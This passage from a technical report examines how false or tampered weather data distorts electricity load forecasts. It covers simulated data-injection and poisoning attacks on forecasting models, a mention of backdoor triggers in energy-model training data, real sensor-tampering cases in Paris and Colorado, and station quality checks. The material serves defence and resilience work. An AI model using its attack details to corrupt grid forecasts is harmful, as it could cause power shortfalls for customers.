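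Over many days, a backcast can make weather look less important than it is. If weather errors are unrelated to the load model's other errors, their squares add up:

total error² = weather error² + other error²

Suppose the weather and non-weather parts of the forecast error are uncorrelated and each is typically 300 MW. The total error is then 424 MW, and perfect weather forecasts would reduce it by only 29%, even though weather accounts for half of the squared error.

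Where no backcast exists, an analyst can multiply the typical temperature error by the change in demand per degree. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) gives both numbers. The best public forecast of the next day's high, the US National Blend of Models, has a typical error of 2.7°F across seven US cities and about 2°F from July to October. In the Chicago area, each degree Fahrenheit above 75°F adds roughly 340 to 480 MW to the evening peak, so an ordinary summer error of 2°F would shift the load forecast by about 700 to 950 MW. This estimate is rough because the temperature error is averaged across all seven cities and the local utility may buy better forecasts. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) similarly estimates that a 1°C error can throw off a load forecast by hundreds of megawatts.

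*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) examines whether load is harder to forecast when it is hot. Across 113,376 hourly forecasts for California, it finds a correlation of only 0.16 between temperature and the size of the load forecast error. The error grows by 24.1 MW per degree Celsius and is only 3.4% larger than average above 30°C. These results don't rule out a large effect from a wrong temperature input, which the analysis does not measure. Load on a very hot day can be easy to forecast if the weather forecast is accurate, but a mild weather forecast for that day would cause a large miss.

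Published accuracy figures often leave out weather error. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, notes that most academic studies test load models with the actual weather, partly because few researchers have archives of old weather forecasts. Li instead chose among models for a medium-sized US utility by how well they performed with real temperature forecasts. This improved accuracy by 2.4% on average, and by 3.1% in the hours when load responds most to temperature. The gain is small, but it shows that the model that performs best with actual weather is not always the best choice for a utility that has to rely on forecasts.

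### What a false live temperature does

A simple load model shows how a false temperature turns into megawatts. Suppose that on summer afternoons a utility's load follows this rule whenever the temperature is above 18°C:

load = base + 300 MW × (temperature − 18°C)

At 33°C, 15 degrees above the threshold, cooling adds 4,500 MW. If the live feed gives 31°C instead, the load forecast is 600 MW too low. The same two-degree error lowers the forecast by only 300 MW when the true temperature is 19°C, because just one degree of it lies above the threshold, and it has no effect at 15°C. A utility that tests its exposure on an average spring day could therefore underestimate how much a corrupted weather feed would affect its forecasts.

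A slope of 300 MW per degree is moderate for a large utility. The Chicago figures correspond to about 610 to 860 MW per degree Celsius, so a two-degree error there would shift the forecast by at least 1,200 MW.

Whether anyone would notice an error of 600 MW depends on the system. In New England it would exceed the 400 MW at which forecasters consider issuing a new forecast. Great Britain's system operator, NESO (2026), reported a demand forecasting error of 813 MW for July 2026 and had reported 662 MW for January. A false input that added 600 MW on a few days could easily pass for normal error there. PJM, the largest US grid operator, had an error of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026), but it overestimated load by much more than usual during a winter storm the following January. An operator that bases its alarm thresholds on an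 average month will probably get false alarms during storms, when a real fault would also do the most damage.

The effect also depends on how many locations carry the false value. If a model gives equal weight to 23 weather stations, the number ISO New England uses, a two-degree error at one of them changes the load forecast by only 26 MW. The same error in a weather centre's forecast could reach all 23 stations and change the load forecast by the full 600 MW. *Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) describes this effect in building data. ERA5's local biases did not cancel in totals for buildings that shared the same weather input, so weather data quality limited the accuracy of those totals.

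### What a false training history does

False values in the training history change the slope that the model learns. Suppose the live feed is correct, but the stored temperatures overstate heat above the threshold by 10%. A day that reached 28°C, ten degrees above the threshold, then appears in the archive as 29°C. The demand meters were working, so the archive also holds the true 3,000 MW of cooling load for that day. The fitting software divides this load by 11 degrees instead of ten:

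fitted slope = 3,000 / 11 = 273 MW per degree

On a 33°C day, the model now predicts about 4,091 MW of cooling load (15 × 273). The forecast is about 409 MW too low, although every live value is correct. The error will recur on every hot day, in proportion to the cooling load, until someone corrects the historical data and refits the model.

Random errors in the history do less harm. They multiply the slope by V / (V + E), the same factor that governs a model's best response to an uncertain forecast. If temperatures on hot days have a spread of 5 degrees and the stored values carry random errors of 1 degree, the factor is 25/26, and the slope falls by about 4%, to 288 MW per degree. The fitted line still passes through the average hot day, so the forecast error grows with distance from that average. If the average hot day is 8 degrees above the threshold, the model under-forecasts the 33°C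 day by about 80 MW. The reduction in slope grows quickly with the size of the random errors, reaching 14% for errors of 2 degrees and 50% for errors of 5 degrees.

In the extreme case, the stored weather has almost no connection to the real weather. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) describes what looks like an accidental example from Erbil, Iraq. Most of the weather record in a dataset of household demand behaves like one annual sequence reused for other years. Adding this weather did not improve the forecasts, and no model predicted a jump in heating demand in December 2024. The paper identifies the bad weather record as the most likely cause of the poor results. It also gives two other possible reasons, that past consumption already reflects slow changes in temperature and that the meters miss cooling that runs on private generators.

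The effect also depends on which days are wrong. Suppose the history contains 200 hot days, and a poorly shaded sensor reads 3 degrees too high on the ten hottest, which average 18 degrees above the threshold. This lowers the slope of a linear fit by about 7%. The same error on ten randomly chosen days would lower it by less than 2%. An analyst with little time should therefore check the hottest and coldest days in the archive first.

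A constant offset does little harm if the training history and the live feed share it. If a station has always read 2 degrees too high, the model learns a threshold of 20°C instead of 18°C, and the two errors cancel. They cancel only partly if the programmer fixed the threshold at 18°C, because the model then misjudges days near it. The serious errors come from a mismatch between the two sets of data:

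| Fault | Training history | Live feed | Forecast error at 33°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low live reading | Correct | 2 degrees too low | −600 MW |
| Old offset, since repaired | 2 degrees too high | Correct | −600 MW |
| Constant offset | 2 degrees too high | 2 degrees too high | About 0 |
| Overstated heat in the archive | 10% too much above 18°C | Correct | −409 MW |
| Overstated heat throughout | 10% too much above 18°C | 10% too much above 18°C | About 0 |
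| Random errors in the archive | Spread of 1 degree | Correct | About −80 MW |

The second row implies that a vendor that corrects an old two-degree bias without telling its customers will make their load forecasts 600 MW worse overnight. Utilities need to be told about corrections as much as faults, and they need a corrected history to retrain their models.

Defects in stored temperatures are common enough to take seriously. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020) write in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting* that the temperature histories power companies buy may still have many defects after the vendor's quality control, but that many forecasters use them "in full faith". For an earlier thesis, *A load-based temperature prediction model for anomaly detection*, Sobhani (2017) removed suspicious temperatures from two datasets, one of them from ISO New England, and got more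 accurate load forecasts from both. He lists only accidental causes of such defects, namely aging instruments, human error and reporting failures.

### Studies that alter live weather inputs

A deliberate error can do more damage than an accidental one of the same size because the attacker can choose its direction and the hours it affects. Day-ahead temperature forecasts are typically wrong by about 1.5°C, so a change of one or two degrees may not look unusual. Several research groups have simulated such attacks, but none of the studies below describes a real one.

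This line of research began in 2019 with Yize Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended their first study from a single point on the grid to whole power networks. The simulated attacker can change, within set limits, the temperatures that reach an already trained neural network. The attacker does not know the model's parameters but has query access, meaning he can send it inputs a limited number of times and see the resulting load forecasts. The more targeted attacks also assume that he knows the layout of the grid.

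The simulated operator uses the false forecast to decide a day ahead which power plants to run, and then has to meet the true demand with those plants. Chen and colleagues tested this on two standard model grids with 14 and 118 connection points. On the smaller grid, altering the temperature inputs by a few degrees caused load shedding (cutting off some customers) with high probability under various settings. On the larger grid, altering forecasts in a limited area had effects across the system.

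These results show that an accurate load model can still be very sensitive to false temperatures. They are weaker evidence that customers would lose power in practice. The simulated operator commits its plants once and sheds load if they can't meet demand, whereas a real control room can revise the forecast, start fast plants or import power. The attack also requires access that is hard to get, because the attacker must intercept data between the weather vendor and the load model and be able to query the model. Chen and colleagues point out that companies selling load forecasts online may let customers query their models. A utility that runs its model on an internal network normally does not offer such access.

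The later *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines the hours after a blackout, when there is much less room for error. It simulates a local distribution network with 123 connection points that faults have split into four separate sections, or microgrids. Each microgrid restarts in stages from its own small generators and batteries, and the restoration plan uses load forecasts to decide how many customers to reconnect at each stage. The attacker again has query access and changes weather inputs, here for forecasts at seven points in the network. The researchers then check whether the resulting plan works with the true loads.

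The effect differed greatly between the microgrids:

| Microgrid | Fewest altered weather values that caused failure | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| First | No failure found | 0% |
| Second | 6 | 22% |
| Third | 8 | 1% |
| Fourth | 4 | 81% |

A more conventional attack that altered 72 values did about the same damage to the second and fourth microgrids and none to the others. The forecasting models evidently depended heavily on a few of their weather inputs, so the number of false values in a feed is a poor measure of the danger.

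The 81% figure should be read with caution. In the fourth microgrid, the plan failed at the second stage because the true load was 2,844 kW rather than the planned 2,822 kW, and the generators could not increase their output quickly enough to cover the 22 kW (0.8%) difference. An error of 21 kW at the first stage had caused no trouble because the generators still had spare capacity. Chao and colleagues assume that the load forecast is accurate apart from the attack. Real forecasts for a few streets are often wrong by more than 0.8%, and they are even harder to make after a blackout. A plan this tight would probably fail without any attacker, so the study is better evidence for the need for spare capacity during restoration than for a risk specific to weather data. It also shows why a utility should compare a forecast error with the reserves available at the time, since the same error can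 be harmless or serious depending on those reserves.

Both studies test the manipulation of live inputs to load models trained on clean data. Neither measures what would happen if the altered weather data entered the archive and the utility later retrained its model on them. An attacker could also act earlier in the supply chain by corrupting the observations given to an AI weather model, as *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) demonstrates.

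### Studies that poison the weather history

Far fewer studies examine poisoned weather fields in a load model's training data than manipulated live inputs. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids and found the same imbalance, which they attribute to an assumption that the training process is secure. That assumption is doubtful for a utility that adds data from an outside weather feed to its training archive each day.

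The review by Agah and colleagues includes one direct example, *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (Liang, He and Chen, 2019). Liang, He and Chen corrupted training data from a public forecasting competition, which degraded both linear regression and neural network models, even when software removed outliers first. According to the review, they altered load data alone, temperature data alone, and both together, and the models were vulnerable in all three cases. The review also cites a 2023 study that poisoned the environmental data used to predict a power plant's output.

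Most other studies of poisoned load models alter the demand records. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), for example, tests a defence by raising a randomly chosen share of past load values and leaving the temperatures correct. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) plant hidden triggers in the training data for forecasts of local energy resources such as solar panels. This attack is mainly a danger when someone else trains the model.

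Researchers have shown that poisoning temperature histories can work, but there is little evidence on how large the effect would be at a working utility. The simple model above gives an estimate of several hundred megawatts for a consistent 10% distortion. A real model also uses recent demand, the time of day and the weather on previous days, which could make the effect smaller or larger. A utility can find out reliably only by testing its own model.

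### A sensitivity test for each supplier

The test needs a copy of the forecasting pipeline that cannot send anything to the control room. Analysts falsify one supplier's data in the copy, retrain the model, and measure how much the load forecast changes. They then restore the correct data and repeat the process for the next supplier.

The analysts first run the copy unchanged to get a baseline. They should use archived weather forecasts for the test days, because observed weather lacks the forecast errors that the model's inputs normally contain. If the load model is a neural network, they should train the baseline model several times, because two networks trained on identical data can give different forecasts. If the forecasts from those runs typically differ by 50 MW, a false input that appears to change the forecast by 40 MW may have had no effect.

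The false data should resemble faults that could happen. A two-degree offset, a 10% overstatement of extreme temperatures, random errors and a feed that repeats yesterday's values would cover many of them. Analysts apply each fault to the live data alone, to the training history alone, and to both. Changing both shows which errors cancel. Six suppliers and four kinds of fault require 72 tests but only 24 retrained models, because each retrained model can run with either correct or false live data.

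If two vendors rely on the same weather centre, analysts should run a separate test that falsifies both feeds together, in proportion to how much each depends on the centre. Combining the weights from the earlier blend example with the 300 MW load model gives the following ranking. The first row assumes that a separate company supplies the temperature history.

| Source | False data | Change in forecast at 33°C |
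|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the temperature history | Heat above 18°C overstated by 10% | −409 MW |
| Weather centre A | Forecast 2 degrees too low | −408 MW |
| First vendor | Forecast 2 degrees too low | −300 MW |
| Weather centre B | Forecast 2 degrees too low | −192 MW |
| Second vendor | Forecast 2 degrees too low | −180 MW |
| Third vendor | Forecast 2 degrees too low | −120 MW |

The supplier of historical weather data ranks equal with the most important weather centre, although its data never enters the live forecast. It arguably should rank first, because a distorted history can affect the forecast for every hot day for months, while a bad live forecast becomes obvious within a day, once the true temperature is known.

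An annual average would hide much of this, because a false summer temperature has no effect in the mild months. The ranking should use the days with the least spare generating capacity. It should also separate forecasts that are too low, which can leave the operator short of power, from those that are too high, which mostly waste money. The analysts should include days when the weather changed abruptly, because on settled days a load model can infer the temperature from the previous day's demand and appear almost unaffected by a false feed.

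A forecast can also change little because the model had little useful weather data to learn from. The models trained on the faulty Erbil weather would probably score well in this test for that reason, so the analysts have to report each model's ordinary accuracy next to its sensitivity.

Using the same two-degree error for every supplier makes the comparison fair, but some suppliers could be wrong by much more before anyone noticed. Analysts can repeat the test using, for each supplier, the largest error that would pass the utility's checks. An unchecked supplier with a modest weight may then rank above a closely checked one with a large weight.

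The test probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. It applies the same change to every hour, while the restoration study found that a few well-chosen values could cause most of the damage. Analysts can partly correct for this by falsifying a few hours at a time for the highest-ranked suppliers. They should also restrict access to the copy and the results. Anyone who can use the copy can query the load model as often as they like, which is the access the simulated attackers needed.

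## Checking data from weather stations, including crowdsourced ones

The largest error a supplier could pass on unnoticed depends on how its data is checked, starting at the weather station. Stations stand in fields, on airfields and in gardens, and people have tampered with them for money.

### The Paris airport case

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The day had apparently peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and the air was already cooling. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives these readings, from a station owned by the national weather service, Météo-France. The station had also recorded a jump of about 4°C on the evening of 6 April.

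Each jump set that day's highest temperature, which people had bet on. Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, used this station to settle its bets on Paris. A user won $14,000 on 6 April, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. On 15 April, a trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds implied a probability of just over half a percent.

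Accounts differ on what the April 15 trader bet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) describes a bet that the high would be 22°C, while Insurance Journal describes one that it would not be 18°C. A recorded high of 22°C would have won either bet.

Several groups noticed the jumps independently. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first one the same evening and later reported the second to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, also reported the readings. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically under set weather conditions, so he was already watching that station closely. Some Polymarket traders questioned the results too.

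Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it had acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. NPR cites the analytics firm Bubblemaps as saying that no other station in the area recorded the spike. The physical findings make tampering more likely than a faulty sensor, although Météo-France declined to give details. Members of online forums suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

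The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket because the site promotes illegal gambling, and mentioned the suspect weather bets in its explanation. Polymarket (2026) said it would challenge the order and was talking to the cybercrime unit. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was continuing, Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports.

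Whoever caused the jumps probably wanted to profit from bets, but an electric utility could have received the same reading. Suppose its load rises by 300 MW for each degree above 18°C, as in the earlier example. If it used this station alone, a reading of 21.9°C would add 1,170 MW of nonexistent cooling load to its forecast. If it averaged 23 stations equally and the other 22 read 16.9°C, the average would stay below 18°C and the forecast would not change.

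The false reading can also distort the training history. It raises the day's high by 3.1 degrees, from 18.8°C to 21.9°C. But even a five-degree error lasting half an hour would raise the 24-hour average by only 0.1 degrees. A load model trained on daily highs is therefore much more exposed to brief tampering than one trained on daily averages.

### Rain gauges and crop insurance

In a longer case in the United States, the Colorado farmers Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers pleaded guilty. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers blocked and damaged rain gauges so that the gauges recorded less rain than fell. Federal crop insurance paid out when rainfall was below normal, so the false readings led to payouts. The National Weather Service operated some of the gauges, which belonged to NOAA, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's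 Office, District of Colorado). Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. They had to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims.

The group tampered with at least 16 stations in Colorado and Kansas, according to AgWeb's *Rain Robbers*. The damage to the gauges came to about $11,000, and the false insurance claims to $3.1 million. Payouts depended on measured rainfall rather than the condition of the crop, so nobody had to inspect a field before paying.

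Forecasters at the weather service's office in Pueblo, Colorado, became suspicious because their radar showed storms passing over stations that reported no rain. Local observers also called about faulty gauges, and technicians found the damage. Separately, the Department of Agriculture noticed unusually high insurance payouts in the area. Radar was a particularly good check because it detects rain by a different method, and the farmers could not alter its readings by tampering with a gauge.

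Jennifer Stark, who then headed the Pueblo office, told AgWeb that the tampering had permanently changed the country's climate record. The farmers wanted insurance money and presumably weren't thinking about forecasting models, but a model trained on the false readings would learn from data that exaggerated the drought.

### How betting changes the incentive

In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This was an integrity check on data in transit and would not have detected temperatures falsified by a bribed official.

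Kalshi, a US prediction market, says trading in its weather and climate contracts has risen 500% in a year and is on pace for $1.1 billion a year. To someone considering tampering, the total matters less than the amount bet on a single instrument's readings. The two suspect Paris contracts together attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

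Betting also gives people a reason to look for bad data. WindBorne Systems, a company that launches weather balloons and runs an AI forecasting model, encouraged an intern to trade on its forecasts. Its chief executive, John Dean, told Carrier Management (2026) that trading had shown him how noisy official station data can be, because direct sun can make a sensor read too high. WindBorne then changed how it prepares its model's training data. The errors were accidental, and the company might have taken longer to notice them without money at stake. However, bettors mostly watch the stations that settle bets, so a remote station that matters to a utility may not get this scrutiny.

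The two betting platforms have responded differently to the risk of tampering. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts on 19 April to the station at Le Bourget airport, whose instrument is also vulnerable. In August 2026, Kalshi announced an agreement to settle some of its contracts on data from The Weather Company. Its market on New York City's daily high temperature had already switched from National Weather Service data on 14 August, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026).

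Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and with a weather model's analysis before Kalshi uses them. Its system takes in government observations and readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Someone who heats one thermometer is therefore less likely to win a bet on Kalshi. But a cheat now has a reason to attack the company's processing or the private stations that feed it, and a successful attack could unintentionally affect its other customers. There is no sign that this has happened, and it would be harder than tampering with one sensor.

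There is also no known public case of anyone tampering with a weather station to mislead an electric utility. In the documented cases, people did it to win bets or collect insurance payouts. The more immediate risk for a utility is probably receiving a false reading meant to mislead someone else.

### Checks on a single station

Most bad readings come from ordinary faults, such as a failing sensor or a missing sunshade, and the standard checks are designed to find these faults. Software usually runs the simplest checks first.

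A limit check rejects values that are physically impossible or far outside the local climate. It catches a humidity of 130% or an error code of −999 stored as a temperature. It would not have caught the Paris reading, because 21.9°C is an ordinary temperature for a spring afternoon there. Narrower limits for each month and hour would catch more errors, but they could also reject a genuine record. The software should therefore send a plausible reading outside the usual range to an analyst instead of deleting it automatically.

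A rate-of-change check flags sudden jumps in temperature. The Paris temperature rose by an average of 0.42 degrees per minute, so a limit of 3 degrees per minute would probably have missed it, but a limit of 4 degrees in 15 minutes would have flagged it. That limit would also flag some real thunderstorms and cold fronts. Those usually bring a sudden fall in temperature, so a utility could reasonably set a lower limit for sudden warming in the evening than for sudden cooling.

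The result also depends on how often the readings arrive. An hourly feed could miss a brief spike, or show it as a five-degree rise between two readings, which can be normal on a sunny morning. A related check flags a temperature that stays exactly the same for hours, usually because a sensor or data connection has stopped updating. Neither check detects slow drift. A sensor whose error grows by a hundredth of a degree a day never shows a suspicious jump, but after a year it reads 3.65 degrees too high.

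The next check compares different measurements from the same station. The dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense from the air, cannot normally be higher than the air temperature. This simple test would also have passed the Paris reading if something had warmed the air around the sensor. Heating air without adding or removing water lowers its relative humidity in a predictable way:

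new humidity = old humidity × e(old temperature) / e(new temperature)

Here e is the vapour pressure of saturated air, about 19.2 hectopascals at 16.9°C and 26.3 at 21.9°C. The warming alone would have reduced a relative humidity of 60% to 44% and left the dew point unchanged at about 9°C.

A real change of air usually affects the dew point, wind or pressure as well as the temperature. A sudden evening rise in temperature with no change in the other three suggests a heat source close to the sensor. The drop in humidity at Charles de Gaulle fits that explanation, but it doesn't show whether the source was a person with a hairdryer or, say, exhaust from a parked vehicle.

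### Comparing a station with its neighbours

The most useful check for a reading like this compares it with other stations nearby. Suppose ten neighbours have a median temperature of 16.8°C. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures their spread. To find it, the software takes each neighbour's distance from the median and then takes the median of those distances. If the MAD is 0.4 degrees, the score for a reading of 21.9°C is:

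score = (reading − median) / (1.4826 × MAD) = (21.9 − 16.8) / (1.4826 × 0.4) = 8.6

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the readings follow a normal distribution. A common rule flags anything above 3 or 3.5, and a score of 8.6 is well above both. The neighbours in this example are invented, but the reading is the one from Paris.

The median and MAD hardly change when one reading is wrong. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well, especially if the software included the suspect reading in the calculation. Adding the false value to these ten neighbours raises the mean to about 17.3°C and the standard deviation to about 1.6 degrees, so the false value scores only 2.9. No single value among 11 can score above 3.02 this way, however extreme, because it inflates the standard deviation used to judge it.

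The software has to allow for real differences between stations when it compares them. Air is typically about 0.65°C cooler for each 100 metres of height, so a station 300 metres above its neighbours should read about 2°C lower. Some local differences are much larger, such as the one between Boston and nearby Bedford, so a simple neighbour check could reject a correct reading. A better check compares a station's current difference from its neighbours with its usual difference in similar weather.

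The check also needs a minimum spread. If ten neighbours agree so closely that the MAD is 0.1 degrees, a harmless difference of 0.6 degrees gets a score of 4. Treating any MAD below 0.3 as 0.3 would reduce that score to 1.3.

The threshold is a compromise between missed errors and false alarms. A utility with 23 stations and hourly readings checks 552 temperatures a day. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would flag about 1.5 good readings a day, while a threshold of 5 would flag almost none. Real weather produces more extreme scores than that distribution predicts, so the true number of false alarms would be higher.

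With a MAD of 0.4 degrees, an error has to exceed 1.8 degrees to fail at a threshold of 3, and 3 degrees to fail at a threshold of 5. An analyst needs figures like these for the sensitivity test that uses the largest error a utility's checks would miss. The limits rise when a front is crossing the area or cold air collects in valleys, because readings from neighbouring stations differ more. A false reading is therefore easier to hide on days when temperature is hard to forecast.

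When a reading fails a check, the software can replace it in the live forecast with an estimate from neighbouring stations. It should keep the original reading and record which check it failed. If the software overwrites the reading, nobody can later find out whether a sensor was breaking down, someone was interfering with it, or the check itself was wrong.

### Crowdsourced stations

Neighbour checks need enough nearby stations, and official stations are often too far apart. Crowdsourced stations can fill the gaps, particularly in cities, where many people own one.

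Netatmo, a French company, sells home weather stations with a small outdoor module that measures temperature and humidity. The indoor unit sends readings about every five minutes over the owner's internet connection. Netatmo puts the outdoor readings on a public map if the owner shares them, and other organisations can collect them through its API. Weather Underground, which belongs to The Weather Company, accepts data from many makes of station. Public agencies run similar schemes, including the UK Met Office's Weather Observations Website and the Citizen Weather Observer Program in the United States.

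The owners decide where to put their instruments, so some sensors hang against a warm wall or in direct sun, and others end up indoors. An owner may also enter the wrong location, or move house without updating it. Official stations have faults too, as WindBorne found, but a weather service can at least set siting standards and send a technician.

National weather services nevertheless find the data useful. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute has used Netatmo temperatures since 2018 to correct the forecasts on Yr, its public weather service. The readings help most where official stations are sparse and cold air settles in places the weather model cannot resolve. A survey by EUMETNET, a network of European national weather services, found that some members were already using data from private stations in daily operations while others were still experimenting.

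A utility may also use crowdsourced data without knowing it, because a vendor can blend thousands of readings from private stations into the single "current temperature" it delivers for a city. The inventory of weather inputs therefore needs to record whether a vendor uses crowdsourced stations, which networks they belong to, and what happens to readings that fail the vendor's checks.

CrowdQC+ is free software for screening crowdsourced temperatures. It first looks for stations with identical coordinates, because these often have a default location that the owner never corrected. It then adjusts the readings for elevation and compares each one with all the others taken in the area at the same time. By default, it rejects readings that would fall in the lowest 1% or highest 5% of a normal distribution. The upper limit is stricter because sun and warm walls make sensors read too high more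 often than too low.

The software then drops a station for a whole month if more than a fifth of its readings fail, or if its temperatures do not rise and fall closely enough with the area's median. Another check compares each station with its immediate neighbours, mainly to find sensors heated by the sun. The developers tested CrowdQC+ on a year of data from hundreds of Netatmo stations in Amsterdam and another year of data from Toulouse. Data cleaned by CrowdQC+ agreed better with professional stations than data cleaned by the previous version.

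Quality checks reject some good data, so a high rejection rate does not by itself mean that a network is bad. The default limits in CrowdQC+ would reject about 6% of normally distributed readings even if every sensor were perfect. That loss is acceptable when hundreds of other stations cover the same city, but it would be a poor trade-off for a utility with only one station near a critical power line. Vendors that advertise how much bad data they remove should also report how much good data they lose, which they can estimate by running the same checks on well-maintained professional stations.

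### When many neighbours are wrong together

All these comparisons depend on most of the neighbours being right. Consider ten stations with correct temperatures of 16.0, 16.3, 16.4, 16.6, 16.8, 16.8, 17.0, 17.2, 17.3 and 17.6°C. Their median is 16.8°C and their MAD is 0.4°C, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose that seven of them read 3°C too high, and only the stations at 16.4°C and 17.3°C and one of the two at 16.8°C are still correct. The table shows how the neighbour check would then score a false reading of 21.9°C and a correct one of 16.8°C.

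| Condition of the ten neighbours | Median | MAD | Score of false 21.9°C | Score of correct 16.8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 16.8°C | 0.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Seven read 3 degrees too high | 19.45°C | 0.65 | 2.5 | −2.7 |
| All read 3 degrees too high | 19.8°C | 0.4 | 3.5 | −5.1 |

With seven bad neighbours, the correct reading scores slightly worse than the false one, and both pass at a threshold of 3. With ten, the check rejects the correct reading by a wider margin than the false one. Adding more stations would not help if they had the same fault.

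This can happen by accident. On a clear, calm afternoon, the sun can heat many poorly shaded sensors at once. A faulty software update could shift every station of one make, and an error on the network's server could alter readings from thousands of working stations. CrowdQC+ needs no professional stations for comparison, so it can be used almost anywhere, but this also leaves it exposed to such faults. If the whole network is three degrees too warm, the software treats the warm median as normal. Its correlation check would also miss the fault, because adding three degrees to every reading leaves the correlation unchanged.

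Someone could also cause a shared error deliberately. Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who remotely alters readings at many stations by amounts small enough that each reading looks plausible on its own, in their MIT Technology Review opinion article *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*. They say existing quality controls struggle to catch this, and that forecasts often have to go out before anyone can complete a careful check, which may take hours or days.

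The four scientists, one of whom works on ECMWF's AIFS, consider the risks relatively manageable for now. Human monitoring or current statistical methods can usually catch tampering at a single station, and data assimilation gives forecasting systems a further filter. The scientists are more worried about where the technology is heading. Researchers at ECMWF are exploring AI models that forecast from raw observations without assimilation, and others are connecting station data to AI agents that could act on it during a storm.

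Kuglitsch and colleagues also describe how the motive could grow from individual betting fraud to national security. In between, they imagine traders who bias forecasts of wind and solar output to move wholesale electricity prices. This scenario is closest to a utility's interests, but it is a warning, and they give no example of it happening. Their judgement that the risk is manageable seems right for a large utility that averages many stations, but it is less reassuring for one that depends on a single remote station or on a vendor that cannot say where its readings come from.

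They recommend continuous monitoring and better physical security for stations, protection against manipulated data throughout AI systems, and a duty to report anomalies along the whole chain from station operator to forecast user. The Paris case especially supports the reporting duty. Infoclimat flagged the first spike on 6 April, but Polymarket kept using the station, and the second spike followed nine days later. A utility that had received a prompt warning could have put the station on a watch list before the second spike.

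A utility can also make shared errors easier to detect by comparing each station with a more varied set of neighbours. Ten Netatmo stations are more likely to share a fault than five Netatmo stations and five of other makes. At least one comparison should come from outside the crowdsourced network, such as a professional station or a recent forecast. If the private stations in a city normally read half a degree above the airport and the gap suddenly grows to three degrees, there is probably a fault in one or the other. The analyst then needs a third source, such as the radar the Pueblo forecasters had, to tell which.

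## Judging the output of the large weather centres

A false reading that passes the station checks can end up in the global forecasts that most vendors build on, which come from ECMWF, NOAA and similar centres. These centres cope well with a single bad instrument because they can compare its readings with millions of other observations. Errors that many observations share are harder for them to find. The centres also announce their upgrades and publish forecast scores.

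### What assimilation does to a false reading

As in the Bradley example, a centre averages new readings with a short earlier forecast. Suppose several stations measure the same air. A false reading at one of them then shifts the estimate by:

shift = error of the reading × (1/R²) / (1/F² + n/R²)

Here F is the expected error of the short forecast, R is the expected error of each reading, and n is the number of stations. If F and R are both 1°C, a single station that reads 5°C too high raises the estimate by 2.5°C. If nine other stations read correctly, the same fault raises the estimate by only 0.45°C.

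Centres also discard readings that differ too much from the short forecast. In this example, a limit of three standard deviations would be 3 × √(1² + 1²), or 4.2 degrees, so the software would drop the 5-degree error. An error just under the limit would still raise the estimate by 2.1 degrees at the lone station, or by 0.4 degrees with nine correct neighbours. Brief spikes like those at the Paris airport would therefore probably have had little effect on a global forecast.

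Errors that stations share are much harder to detect. If all ten stations read 1 degree too high, each reading matches its neighbours and passes the check, and the estimate is 0.9 degrees too high.

A constant error at an isolated station is also hard to detect. Suppose the station always reads 2 degrees too high, each round of assimilation moves the estimate halfway from the forecast to the reading, and the short forecast carries the resulting error forward in full. The estimate is 1 degree too high after the first round, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. Meanwhile the gap between the reading and the forecast shrinks from 2 degrees to 1 and then to 0.5, so the station seems to be getting more accurate. In practice, wind brings in air from elsewhere, which limits how much the error builds up.

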